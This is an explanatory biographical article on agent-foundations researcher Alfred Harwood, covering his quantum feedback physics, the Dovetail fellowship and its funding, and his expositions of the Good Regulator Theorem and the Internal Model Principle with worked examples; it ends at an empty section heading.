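# Alfred Harwood: career and research in agent foundations

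## From quantum physics to running the Dovetail fellowship

Alfred Harwood is a physicist by training who works on agent foundations, the branch of research that tries to say, often in mathematics, what an agent is and what properties agents must have. He and another researcher, Alex Altair, run a fellowship at Dovetail, a small group in the field. He publishes most of his writing on the subject on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of agent foundations takes place, and on the related AI Alignment Forum. People there often cite old theorems from cybernetics and control theory in one-line form, such as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In his posts, Harwood goes back to the papers, works through the proofs and checks whether the one-line versions follow. He has also argued against the widely discussed hypothesis that the world itself favours certain abstractions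 over others.

### The problem and its vocabulary

Researchers in agent foundations use "agent" for anything that seems to steer the world towards some outcomes and away from others. They work on questions such as exactly why a chess program counts as an agent but a falling rock doesn't, even though both end up somewhere predictable.

The agent-like structure problem asks whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one inside, for example with a model of the world and a process for searching through possible actions. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces the idea within the field to a short post by Scott Garrabrant in 2019. John Wentworth popularized it, setting out a version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offering a bounty for progress. The answer is not obvious. A program that follows the left-hand wall, for example, will get through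 any maze without loops. It seems to an onlooker to be heading for the exit on purpose, but it has no map and does no planning.

A selection theorem is a result of the form "systems selected for doing X well must have property Y". Suppose someone tests thousands of devices and keeps only those that hold a room at 20 degrees in any weather. A simple selection theorem would be that every device kept has some part whose state varies with the temperature of the room or the weather outside. An answer to the agent-like structure problem would be a much more ambitious selection theorem, where X is successful steering and Y is having the inner workings of an agent.

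Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. A regulator is the part of a system that acts to restrict what the rest does. Entropy matters for Harwood's work because one way to define a good regulator is by how low it keeps the entropy of the outcome.

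### Feedback in quantum physics

Harwood studied Natural Sciences and then completed a PhD in physics at University College London on feedback loops in quantum mechanics, according to Dovetail's *Contributors* page. In everyday engineering, feedback means measuring a system and correcting it. Quantum mechanics complicates this because a measurement disturbs the system and turns quantum information into an ordinary classical record. Physicists therefore distinguish measurement-based feedback from coherent feedback. In measurement-based feedback, an experimenter measures the system's output and uses the result to decide what to do next. In coherent feedback, mirrors and similar components send light that leaks out of the system back in without anyone measuring it, so the information stays quantum.

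Harwood and Serafini (2019), in *Ultimate squeezing through coherent quantum feedback*, compared how well the two methods produce squeezing, which reduces the uncertainty in one property of a light field but increases it in a paired property. Their system was a single mode of light in a leaky cavity, with a squeezing interaction of strength χ and a leak of rate γ. They scored each method by σ, which is twice the variance of the squeezed property and equals 1 for empty space. With no feedback and at zero temperature, σ settles at γ/(χ + γ). The system is stable only while χ is smaller than γ, so σ cannot fall below one half. Physicists call this the 3 dB limit, because halving the noise reduces it by about 3 decibels.

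Coherent feedback can greatly improve weak squeezing, bringing σ arbitrarily close to one half but never below it. Harwood and Serafini proved that this limit holds for any passive loop, meaning any arrangement of beam splitters, phase shifters and losses that contains no squeezing source of its own. Continuous measurement can go below this limit. With a perfect detector at zero temperature, σ is 1 − χ/γ, which approaches zero as χ approaches γ. Coherent feedback still does better when χ is below half of γ. Above that point, measurement does better if the detector is efficient enough. At χ = 0.75γ, for example, their formula gives a threshold efficiency of 50 per cent. The experimenter does not need to act on the readings, because the measurement record alone reduces uncertainty about the light.

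Harwood then worked with Serafini and Matteo Brunelli to study coherent feedback in optomechanics, where light cools a moving object (2020). The three later compared coherent and measurement-based feedback over a wider range of tasks (2022). In the later paper, measurement usually worked better for cooling, while coherent feedback worked better for assisting operations. For flipping the state of a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, the best possible fidelity was 1 with coherent feedback and two thirds with measurement.

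The regulators in Harwood's later posts resemble these loops. In both, one part of a system acts to narrow the range of what another part does, and the question is how much it benefits from information. But the resemblance may not reflect a continuous interest in feedback. When introducing themselves on the forum, Harwood mentioned recently taking part in AI Safety Camp 2024 and thinking since then about the agent-like structure problem, but did not mention physics.

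### From AI Safety Camp to the first fellowship

In January 2024, Harwood joined Altair's project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which newcomers work on a research project under an experienced lead. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair names Harwood as one of the six people on the team, who worked on the problem for a few hours a week.

In their framework, an environment interacts with a "policy", a deliberately neutral word for something that may or may not be an agent. The environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and emits an action, and the environment then changes and emits the next observation. The team planned to run every policy in a wide range of environments, score the results, discard the low scorers and ask what internal structure the remaining policies have. Their working guess was that agent structure consists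 of a world model that improves with observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the result of each action, and a representation of values that is used to choose among the predictions.

Altair hoped for a formula that would give the least agent structure a policy could have, based on its length as a program, its running time and its performance. He wanted this partly because many arguments about dangerous AI rely on informal estimates of how many scheming or harmless systems would pass a given training process, and he hoped to give such estimates a mathematical basis. One obstacle is the lookup table, a program that stores a response to every possible history of observations. Harwood later wrote a post on when good behaviour rules one out. The camp was too short to produce a theorem, and by Altair's account the team did not even have a conjecture, because most of the objects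 in the formula were still undefined. He said a disproof would excite him as much as a proof.

In September 2024 Altair advertised for collaborators in *Work with me on agent foundations independent fellowship*. He had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks from AI and other long-term dangers. His later *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* gives the amount as $60,000. Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and accepted three. He automatically gave a fourth place to someone from the camp project who had kept working with him part-time. Altair does not name this person, but Harwood is the only member of the camp team who also appears among Dovetail's contributors.

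The other three were students. José Pedro Faustino was an undergraduate in mathematics and computer science at the University of São Paulo. Dalcy Ku, a Harvard undergraduate, was interested in the properties that agents and learning systems converge on under selection. Daniel C, a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London, worked on ontology identification, roughly the problem of finding which parts of a system's internal model represent which things in the world.

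By mid-February 2025 the four fellows had worked about 1,000 paid hours between them, and Altair had extended the original three months by another four. They had published eight posts on LessWrong: four explainers, two with original results that Altair called small, and two opinion pieces. They had written no papers because Altair thought there was nothing yet to put in one. He also wrote that he had not produced a result himself in three years of research, and that he could not keep up with four technical projects at once. He defended the time spent on explainers, arguing that most research is badly explained and that writing an explanation shows the writer where his own understanding stops. Harwood followed this pattern in his work on regulators, first explaining the known theorem and then extending it.

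The fellowship also gave the group its name. Altair wanted the group to be defined by a research agenda rather than by him, and paid for a website that sets out the agenda. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* describes two main bets. The first is that mathematicians can turn many of the currently conceptual arguments for existential risk from AI into theorems. The second is that general features of a system's architecture, such as how strongly it optimises or how close it comes to an ideal agent, largely determine whether it is safe, and that mathematics is an efficient way to study those features. Dovetail concedes that its problems lack clear criteria for success, since part of the work is finding definitions that other researchers will accept. Outsiders therefore have little way to judge the group's progress except by the theorems its members prove.

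### Co-leading Dovetail with British funding

Harwood went from fellow to co-leader during 2025. The money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025), a call for proposals issued that January, offered between £10,000 and £500,000 for projects of up to two years. The call was part of an area called Mathematics for Safe AI. Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) had built that area around the idea of using scientific world models and mathematical proofs to make AI safe. The seed funding was separate from Safeguarded AI, ARIA's larger programme on the same theme.

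ARIA expected to fund about ten proposals but funded 15. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists one of them as "Dovetail Research", under Harwood's name and with the project code MSAI-SE01-P005. It gives no funding figure for the project except the general ceiling of £500,000. Several of the other projects concern formal verification, the use of proofs to check software or hardware, which Dovetail says it does not pursue. ARIA also invited proposals on mathematical theories of AI training and internal representations, which are closer to the group's work. It required most projects to do the bulk of their work in the UK, where Harwood lives, while Altair is in the San Francisco Bay area.

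After receiving the grant, Dovetail (2025) advertised for new fellows and named "Alfred and Alex" as the leaders. Dovetail (2026) did the same for another round the next summer. The terms of the three rounds were as follows:

| | 2024–25 | Winter 2025–26 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Altair | Harwood and Altair | Harwood and Altair |
| Funder | Long-Term Future Fund | ARIA | ARIA |
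| Pay | $25 an hour | £36,000 a year, pro rata | £30 an hour |
| Length | 3 months, then 4 more | 10 weeks, up to a year for some | 10 weeks |
| Group | 4 fellows | about 4 to 6 planned | about 4 to 6 planned |
| Location | anywhere | UK preferred | UK only |

Dovetail promised fellows in both ARIA rounds regular one-to-one meetings with the leaders and asked each fellow for a written report at the end. It warned applicants that newcomers need about six weeks to learn the concepts, which leaves perhaps a month of a ten-week fellowship for research.

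### The fellows of winter 2025–26

The winter fellows presented their projects in January and February 2026, in online talks announced in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*. Léo Cymbalista introduced computational mechanics, which studies how much a system must remember about a process to predict it. Margot Stakenborg, whose background is in theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics, examined what people mean by "world model". Guillermo Martin spoke on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. Winter Cross's title, "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", comes close to stating the agent-like structure problem. Robert Adragna, another fellow, examined the assumptions behind the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis.

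The 2025 advertisement suggested that a fellow might improve on a theorem by Richens and colleagues, who proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough set of goals must carry enough information to reconstruct its environment. Their proof covered only agents that never randomise, in environments they can observe completely. Santiago Cifuentes's project became a paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), which removed both restrictions.

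The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 70 per cent of the time, and an outsider wants to learn this figure from the agent's behaviour. The outsider sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. Either the agent first presses a left-hand button and the door then opens at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or it first presses a right-hand button and the door opens more than 60 times. A competent agent presses the right-hand button because that option is far more likely to succeed. When the outsider raises the number to 80, the agent presses the left. The agent switches near 70, so its first moves reveal the probability. Repeating the procedure for every state and action produces a map of the whole environment.

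Randomising makes the switch harder to locate but doesn't hide it. Cifuentes assumes that the agent's chance of success at each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem requires δ to be less than one half, because otherwise the agent could toss a coin between the two buttons and meet the standard while revealing nothing. The more nearly optimal the agent is, the more it must favour the better button. This is enough to locate the switch, though with less guaranteed accuracy. In the door example, with δ at 0.1 and goals 101 steps long, the original theorem guarantees an estimate within about 0.07 of the true probability, and the new one within about 0.11. In both cases the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the goals' length.

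Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals that the agent must master. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, but the improved proof uses only goals with two alternatives, whose number grows singly exponentially. The error also falls faster, roughly as (log n)/n for goals of length n. This is closer to the "more plausible set of goals" that Dovetail had asked for, though competence at exponentially many goals is still a strong assumption.

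The paper's title uses "contain" in a weak sense. The theorem shows that an outsider can reconstruct the environment from the agent's choices. It does not show that the agent has a separate part that represents the environment, or that it consults such a part when it plans. The camp team had wanted to establish both. Still, the result is a proved selection theorem, and the first fellowship had not produced a paper with one.

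Dovetail called the nature of world models a running theme of its research in its notice for the summer 2026 fellowship. The ARIA grant required the fellowship to finish by mid-August. In the same month, ARIA reorganised its portfolio and moved Mathematics for Safe AI into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

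## The Good Regulator Theorem explained and extended

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that anyone who builds a good regulator has to build a model of the system. Until then, they wrote, people had treated modelling as one method among many. In their summary, they stated that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, which ordinarily means that the two share the same structure. They also concluded that the brain, as a regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. The paper had been cited more than 1,700 times by November 2024, when Harwood wrote about it.

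The paper is hard to follow, partly because the theorem comes late and is much weaker than the summary suggests. Before reaching it, the reader must get through five variables, including a "coenetic variable" (a source of disturbance, such as snow at an airport), three different tests of success and a long survey of what "isomorphism" might mean. Conant and Ashby concede that adjusting the definitions could make almost any assertion true, including their own title. They then prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system with the same action. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called theirs "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

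Harwood looked for a readable account of the proof. The best he found was a 44-page primer by Daniel Scholten, whose first 15 pages cover mappings and conditional probability. He wrote a shorter account during the first Dovetail fellowship.

### The proof step by step

Harwood's explanation uses three random variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and Z is the outcome, which S and R determine through a fixed function, Z = ψ(R, S). For a heating controller, S might be the weather, R the heater setting and Z the room temperature. The regulator receives the exact value of S before it acts. Mathematically, the regulator is just a rule, P(R|S), that gives the probability of each action in each state.

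A "good" regulator must make the entropy of Z as low as possible without being unnecessarily complex. Conant and Ashby use "unnecessarily complex" to mean needlessly random. If two actions lead to the same outcome, a regulator that chooses between them at random is worse than one that always takes the same action. Harwood adopts the complexity criterion because the original paper does, and leaves readers to debate whether it is convincing.

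The proof depends on the fact that moving probability from one outcome to another that is already at least as likely always lowers the entropy. Three outcomes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, have an entropy of about 1.49 bits. Moving 0.1 from the second to the first gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy falls to about 1.37 bits.

To see why, take any two outcomes and let λ be their combined probability. The total entropy is then

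H(Z) = λH(Z′) + (1 − λ)H(Y) + g(λ),

where Z′ is the choice between those two outcomes, Y is the choice among all the others, and g(λ) is the entropy of the choice between the two groups. Moving probability between the two outcomes changes only H(Z′). This term is largest when the split is even and shrinks as the split becomes more lopsided. The underlying fact is that entropy is concave, meaning that a mixture of two distributions has at least as much entropy as the weighted average of the two.

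Suppose that a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy, but that in some state s it sometimes produces outcome a and sometimes outcome b. One of these outcomes, say a, must be at least as likely overall as the other. If the regulator produced a instead of b in state s, probability would move from b to a and the entropy would fall, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as low as possible. Therefore an optimal regulator produces only one outcome in each state, which makes Z a deterministic function of S. This is the lemma, which Harwood says contains 90 per cent of the theorem's substance.

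The lemma still allows the regulator to choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. The ban on needless randomness leaves only one action for each state. R is therefore a deterministic function of S, which is the whole theorem. The theorem holds for any probabilities of the states, although, as Conant and Ashby note, the best function may change with them.

### A worked example and the word "model"

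Imagine a dial with positions 0, 1 and 2, starting at 0. A random disturbance S turns it by 0, 1 or 2 places, each with probability one third. The regulator then turns it a further R places, and after position 2 the dial goes back round to 0. The table gives the final position Z:

| | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| R = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the regulator always takes the same action, all three final positions remain equally likely and Z has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of entropy. If it chooses R = 0 when S = 0, R = 2 when S = 1 and R = 1 when S = 2, the dial always ends at 0 and the entropy is zero. If it instead tosses a coin between R = 0 and R = 1 when S = 0, but otherwise follows the same rule, the dial ends at 0 five times in six and at 1 the rest of the time. The randomness raises the entropy to about 0.65 bits, as the lemma requires. Two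 other rules also give zero entropy, one by always bringing the dial to 1 and the other by always bringing it to 2.

In this example each value of S requires a different action, so anyone who watches the regulator can work out what the disturbance was. In that weak sense, the regulator might be said to model S. But suppose it gains a fourth action, a brake that holds the dial at 0 whatever the disturbance. A regulator that always applies the brake achieves zero entropy without any randomness, so it meets both criteria. Its action is still a deterministic function of S, but the function is constant, so an observer can't learn anything about S from the action.

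Harwood concludes that it makes no sense to call such a regulator a model. He writes that a generous reader could at most treat the theorem as giving a necessary condition for modelling, not a sufficient one. He prefers to regard it as a neat result about random variables and entropy. Wentworth objects that a regulator that receives S and copies it out as R would also count as a model, however complicated the system was.

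### A regulator with partial information

Wentworth's repair gives the regulator an observation X, which may only partly reveal S, instead of S itself. If X determines S exactly, the original proof still applies. When X doesn't determine S, Wentworth replaced the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, which is the average value of the outcome on some scale of preferences. He showed that the simplest optimal regulator depends only on P(S|X), the probabilities of the system's states given the observation. It behaves as if it calculated those probabilities, then discarded X and acted on the result.

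Wentworth was not sure whether this also held for regulators that minimise entropy. Expected utility is easy to handle because maximising it after each observation also maximises it overall, but entropy lacks the equivalent property. If one observation always leads to outcome a and another, equally likely, always leads to outcome b, the entropy is zero after each observation but 1 bit overall. The best response to one observation therefore depends on what the regulator does after the others.

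In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2025) proved that the result does hold for entropy. His version covers regulators with partial information, such as one that sees only the first five bits of a ten-bit string. It also lets chance affect the outcome even when S and R are fixed, and drops Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

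The proof again uses the concavity of entropy. Suppose that after some observation x the regulator takes action r₁ with probability q and action r₂ otherwise, while its behaviour after every other observation stays fixed. The overall distribution of Z is then a mixture of the distributions that would result from always taking r₁ after x and from always taking r₂. If these differ, the mixture has more entropy than at least one of them, so the regulator would do better to always take the action that gives the lower entropy. If they are the same, randomising does not reduce entropy, and the second criterion rules it out. Because each distribution already includes what happens after all the other observations, the dependence that worried Wentworth does not affect the argument.

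Harwood then considers two observations that imply the same probabilities for S. Responding to them with different actions would be like randomising after a single combined observation, so it either raises the entropy or adds complexity without any benefit. A good regulator must therefore respond to both with the same action, which makes its action a function of P(S|X).

The theorem applies only to behaviour. As Harwood points out, a regulator that meets both criteria need not calculate any probabilities internally, and the same is true of the original theorem and of Wentworth's expected-utility version. The constant regulator also remains possible, since in some set-ups the same response is best for every observation. For the agent-like structure problem, the generalisation therefore helps describe how an agent behaves but does not show how it must be built.

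Wentworth had also proved a stronger theorem that does concern what the regulator stores internally. In this version, the regulator first receives X and stores a summary of it, M. It later receives information that determines which decision it faces, and it acts on that information together with M. Suppose X gives the chance of rain tomorrow and the later information is the odds on a bet about rain. A regulator that stored only "rain likely" could not respond correctly to every bet, because some odds are worth taking when the chance is 70 per cent but not when it is 60.

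Wentworth's theorem assumes that the regulator acts optimally while storing as little information as possible. It also assumes that the possible later decisions are varied enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities for S, the best action differs in at least one decision. Then M must contain only the probabilities P(S|X), in some encoding. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "model". But Wentworth built a separate store into the set-up, so the theorem establishes what the store must contain, not that a good regulator must have one.

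### The thermostat objections

Harwood treats low entropy as generally necessary for a regulator to be useful, but not sufficient. Harwood's first post illustrates this with Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (about 177°C), which is an excellent regulator by the entropy criterion.

A commenter on the 2025 post pressed the objection. Harwood replied that a thermostat could average 25°C while the room varied between −25°C and 75°C, and that a better one would keep it in a narrow band around 25°C. The commenter answered that a thermostat that kept the room in an equally narrow band around 40°C would be worse. Harwood suggested that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might be a better name, but thought it too late to change after 55 years. He called the set-up a toy model and said it was probably useless for most practical control engineering. He studied it because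 reducing entropy is one component of pursuing a goal.

The commenter also complained that the theorem leaves out time, whereas a real regulator keeps something steady from one moment to the next. Harwood suggested imagining that the process repeats with no memory between rounds. A regulator that follows the same rule each round and minimises the entropy of Z then keeps Z as close to constant as possible. For continuous processes, he pointed to the Internal Model Principle, a related result from control theory.

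Another complaint was that the regulator never observes Z, the outcome it is meant to control. Harwood answered that a regulator suited to the dynamics does not need to observe Z, because S and R already determine it as far as anything can. Learning by trial and error would require observing Z, but the theorem concerns optimal behaviour, not how a regulator acquires it. This answer defends the mathematics, but the theorem still does not cover ordinary thermostats, which measure the temperature of the room rather than the weather outside.

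Conant and Ashby knew about regulators of this kind, which they called error-controlled. In their example, one centre in a cow's brain generates heat only after the blood has cooled, while nerves in the skin detect cold air and trigger a response before the blood cools. They considered error control inferior because some error must occur before any correction, so the entropy of the outcome can never reach zero. The rest of their paper concentrates on regulators that respond directly to the cause of a disturbance.

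In the comments on his first post, Harwood proposed dividing a thermostat's operation into short steps, with the temperature at the end of one step influencing the controller in the next. His generalised theorem fits this setup better than the original, because the current room temperature can be the partial observation X. But it still covers only one step at a time, and the best action for the next minute may not be the best over a whole day.

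*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) includes a target, time and feedback from the start. An agent and its environment are modelled as two deterministic machines that affect each other at every step. An observer specifies a "good set" of acceptable states, such as all those in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent counts as a good regulator if the agent and environment have some set of joint states, all acceptable, that they never leave once inside.

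They proved that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. Suppose that, within the collection, the room is between 19°C and 22°C whenever a thermostat's heater is on, and between 21°C and 25°C whenever it is off. The observer can then treat "on" as the belief that the temperature is between 19°C and 22°C. These beliefs are lists of possibilities without probabilities.

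This theorem applies to far more regulators than Conant and Ashby's, but it does so by making the model partly a matter of interpretation. Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer might attribute different ones. The model can also be trivial. A device with a single internal state could have only one belief, for example that the room is somewhere between 19°C and 25°C, and would never revise it. Virgo and colleagues use such trivial models to explain how many simple artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model.

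### Counting the information a regulator needs

Other researchers have asked how much information about the system a regulator must use, which avoids having to decide what counts as a model. Mutual information, written I(S; R), is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. A theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, which a LessWrong post of December 2025 presents as a selection theorem, relates it to entropy:

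H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S; R).

The left-hand side is the reduction in entropy from the initial state to the outcome. B is the largest reduction that a "blind" regulator, whose actions are independent of S, could achieve from any initial distribution. Each bit of reduction beyond B requires at least one bit of information about S. The post compares earplugs, which block sound without responding to it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which must pick up the incoming sound to produce its inverse.

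For the dial without the brake, B is zero, because turning it by a fixed amount only rearranges the positions. A regulator that always brings the dial to 0 must therefore have at least 1.58 bits of information about the disturbance. With the brake, B rises to 1.58 bits and the required information falls to zero, so the inequality distinguishes two cases that the Good Regulator Theorem treats alike. It also covers imperfect regulators, such as the one that sometimes tosses a coin, which reduces the entropy by 0.93 bits and so must have at least that much information. Having information does not guarantee a reduction in entropy, since a regulator that turned the dial by the same amount as the disturbance would have all 1.58 bits but would not reduce the entropy at all.

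A fellow in Dovetail's 2026 programme identified a weakness in the baseline B. Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that someone needs to go out suitably dressed. Staying at home every day always fails, so its outcome is also perfectly predictable. This blind policy makes B so large that, under the inequality, even a person who dresses correctly 99 per cent of the time needs no information.

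The fellow replaced entropy with distance from a goal, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different. In the new theorem, a policy that meets the goal exactly must have at least as many bits of information about the environment as the best blind policy's average divergence from the goal. In the rain example, the best blind policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take an umbrella, which has a divergence of 1 bit. Someone who always chooses correctly must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. For policies that fall short of the goal, the bound needs a correction term. The new measure also solves the problem of the overheated thermostat, because reliably reaching the wrong temperature no longer counts as success. The fellow used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol extensively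 for the proofs.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is also limited to a single step, as Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They studied an agent that collects rewards over many steps in an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. The agent sees which state it is in and always takes the same action in a given state. Someone who knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about it by learning which policy is optimal. With three states and two actions, that is 3 bits.

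The proof divides the possible environments according to which policy is optimal. Swapping the labels of the actions shows that each of the mⁿ policies is optimal in an equal share of environments. Ties are so rare that they do not affect the calculation. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ, which provides n log₂ m bits of information. The result holds for any reward that is a non-constant function of the state.

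*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent that is competent at many goals. Harwood and colleagues need only one goal, but they have to assume that the agent is exactly optimal, has no memory and never randomises, and they recover much less of the environment. The n log₂ m bits are just enough to write down the agent's policy, while the environment's probabilities are real numbers, which generally can't be specified exactly in a finite number of bits.

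## The Internal Model Principle and its weaknesses

The Good Regulator Theorem leaves out how a system changes over time. Such change is central to the Internal Model Principle, a result from control theory. Its usual summary is that "a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its environment", which Harwood calls "one of those sentences where every word needs a footnote". Harwood, Altair and José Pedro Faustino wondered whether a few small changes could turn the principle into a selection theorem showing that anything that optimises well must contain a world model.

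The principle began with systems described by linear equations. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) studied regulators that keep working after small changes in the system's parameters. Such a regulator needs feedback from the variable it controls and, inside the feedback loop, a copy of the dynamics of the signals it has to follow or cancel. For example, a car on a steady hill needs extra throttle, and its cruise control must keep supplying it even when the speed error is zero. Engineers solve this with an integrator, which adds up past errors and holds its total while the error is zero. This total stays constant, as the slope does, so the controller reproduces the dynamics of the hill.

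Wonham published an abstract version without the equations in 1976, and Harwood explained it in *The Internal Model Principle* (2025). Wonham implies that the linear result is a special case, though Harwood has not checked this.

### The set-up and its two strong assumptions

A joint state x is a pair (s, w), where s is the state of the environment and w is the state of the controller. At each time step, a fixed, deterministic rule α maps x to the next joint state, α(x). A second function, γ(s, w) = w, picks out the controller's state. The set-up has no separate actions because α already includes any effect that the environment and controller have on each other.

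The good joint states, such as those in which a room is at the right temperature, form a set K. The principle expresses successful control as a set X₊ inside K that the system never leaves, meaning that if x is in X₊, so is α(x). Wonham also assumes that every controller state occurs somewhere in K, which Harwood prefers to treat as a definition. A controller may pass through other states on its way to K, but the theorem does not cover them.

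The first strong assumption, feedback structure, is that inside K the controller's next state depends only on its present one. If two good joint states have the same controller state, so do their successors. Harwood read Wonham's explanation about twenty times with the impression that this assumption was the opposite of feedback. The name makes sense in the standard diagram of a regulator, where the controller receives only an error signal, the difference between the actual output and the desired one. In a good state the error is zero, so nothing from outside reaches the controller.

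The other assumption is detectability. X₊ is detectable if an observer who knows α and γ could always work out the system's initial joint state in X₊ by watching the controller for ever, without seeing the environment. Harwood reads this as a rule for labelling states, under which two joint states count as one if they lead to exactly the same controller behaviour for ever. He thinks it would be unreasonable to expect a controller to model a difference that never affects it.

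### The theorem and its proof

Under these assumptions, Wonham's theorem has three parts:

1. Exactly one rule ᾱ for the controller alone satisfies ᾱ(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K.
2. The same equation holds for every x in X₊.
3. No two joint states in X₊ have the same controller state.

ᾱ(w) is the controller's new state after the whole system moves one step from any good joint state whose controller is in state w. Feedback structure guarantees that every such joint state gives the same result. The second part follows immediately because X₊ lies inside K, and Harwood is unsure why Wonham states it separately.

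The proof of the third part is by contradiction. Suppose that two different joint states in X₊ have the same controller state. Feedback structure implies that their successors also have the same controller state. Those successors are still in X₊, and therefore in K, so the same argument applies at every later step. The controller then behaves identically forever from both starting points, which contradicts detectability.

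Anyone who knows the controller's state can therefore work out the joint state, including the environment's part, and can predict both by applying ᾱ. In this sense, the controller "models" its environment.

### A heater that cycles with the day

Suppose that the conditions outside a greenhouse cycle through morning, afternoon and night, and that a heater cycles through low, off and high. Three of the nine joint states suit the plants, and the system moves through them in order:

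(morning, low) → (afternoon, off) → (night, high) → (morning, low).

In the other six states, a thermometer sends an error signal that resets the heater. The three good states make up both K and X₊. Each heater setting has a single successor, so feedback structure holds. The settings are all different, so detectability also holds. Anyone who sees the heater on high knows that it is night and that morning comes next.

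The heater could instead have only two settings, on in the morning and at night and off in the afternoon. An observer who watches for long enough can still work out when the system started, since only a night start produces "on, on, off". But feedback structure fails, because "on" sometimes leads to "on" and sometimes to "off". To run without outside help, the heater needs an internal part, such as a timer, to distinguish morning from night. With the timer included, the controller has three states again, as the theorem requires.

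The result is less impressive if the greenhouse is so well insulated that a heater stuck on low keeps the plants comfortable all day. All three joint states are good and feedback structure holds, but the observer sees only "low, low, low" and can't tell them apart. Harwood's labelling rule then merges them into one state, "any time of day". The environment and the controller now have one state each, so they match trivially. Harwood acknowledges this weakness in a footnote, adding that detectability determines how much merging occurs and that not every system collapses this way.

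### Faustino's formal account

Harwood refers readers to Faustino for the full mathematics. Faustino wrote a two-part account during the same fellowship, and the two read each other's drafts. The first part treats the simplest case, in which every state is good, and shows what detectability (which Faustino calls observability) adds. In its example, a robot steps right along the whole numbers, one at a time, while a controller registers only whether the robot's position is even or odd. The controller alternates between two states by itself, so feedback structure holds and a rule ᾱ exists. But the controller cannot distinguish position 2 from position 200, so it tracks the robot only weakly.

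In the second part, an agent chases a target around a ring of squares. The target moves one square to the right each step. The agent stays put until the target lands on its square, then moves with it. On a ring of five squares numbered 0 to 4, with the target at 1 and the agent at 3, the target reaches the agent after two steps, and both then move to 4, 0, 1 and so on. The agent's next move depends on the target's position while the agent is waiting, but once they are together, the agent's own position is enough to determine it.

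Faustino also points out that the controller must have at least as many states as the environment it models. This requirement fits poorly with Faustino's motivating example, a friendly AI that oversees a far more powerful one, unless most of the differences between the powerful system's states can be ignored. Faustino found it so hard to construct non-trivial examples of the theorem that the account includes a request for readers to send some.

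### Objections from readers

In the comments on *The Internal Model Principle*, Winter Cross, who later became a Dovetail fellow, found a mistake in the last step of Harwood's argument. Harwood had concluded that the environment and controller are isomorphic, so the state of one can be inferred from the state of the other. He had numbered the joint states (s₁, w₁), (s₂, w₂) and so on, with each leading to the next. Cross asked whether they might instead form a loop, or whether two might lead to the same next state. Harwood replied "you are correct and I was sloppy", and now warns readers that the passage is "pretty shoddy".

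Loops do no harm, and a finite system must eventually enter one, but states that share a successor matter more. Suppose the greenhouse heater has a start-up setting for its first morning, which works as well as low and also leads to off in the afternoon. The theorem still holds, because (morning, start-up) and (morning, low) have different controller states. The start-up setting implies that it is morning, but in the morning the heater could be on either start-up or low. The controller therefore models the environment, but the environment doesn't model the controller. Harwood would be inclined to merge the two settings, since they do the same thing, but none of Wonham's assumptions requires this.

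Another reader found the whole theorem trivial. Because α is deterministic, each joint state fixes the sequence of joint states that follows. Detectability matches each of those sequences with a sequence of controller states, and feedback structure matches each sequence of controller states with its first member. Joint states must therefore match controller states, so the theorem's assumptions seem to contain its conclusion.

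Harwood answered that this "sounds about right". He thinks Wonham adds the claim that real controllers satisfy these assumptions when they are doing their job. The principle's interest therefore depends on that claim, which the proof does not establish. The proof also makes very little use of the controller's success. K only marks out where the assumptions hold, so a set of terrible states that the system never left would work just as well.

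### Seven proposed repairs

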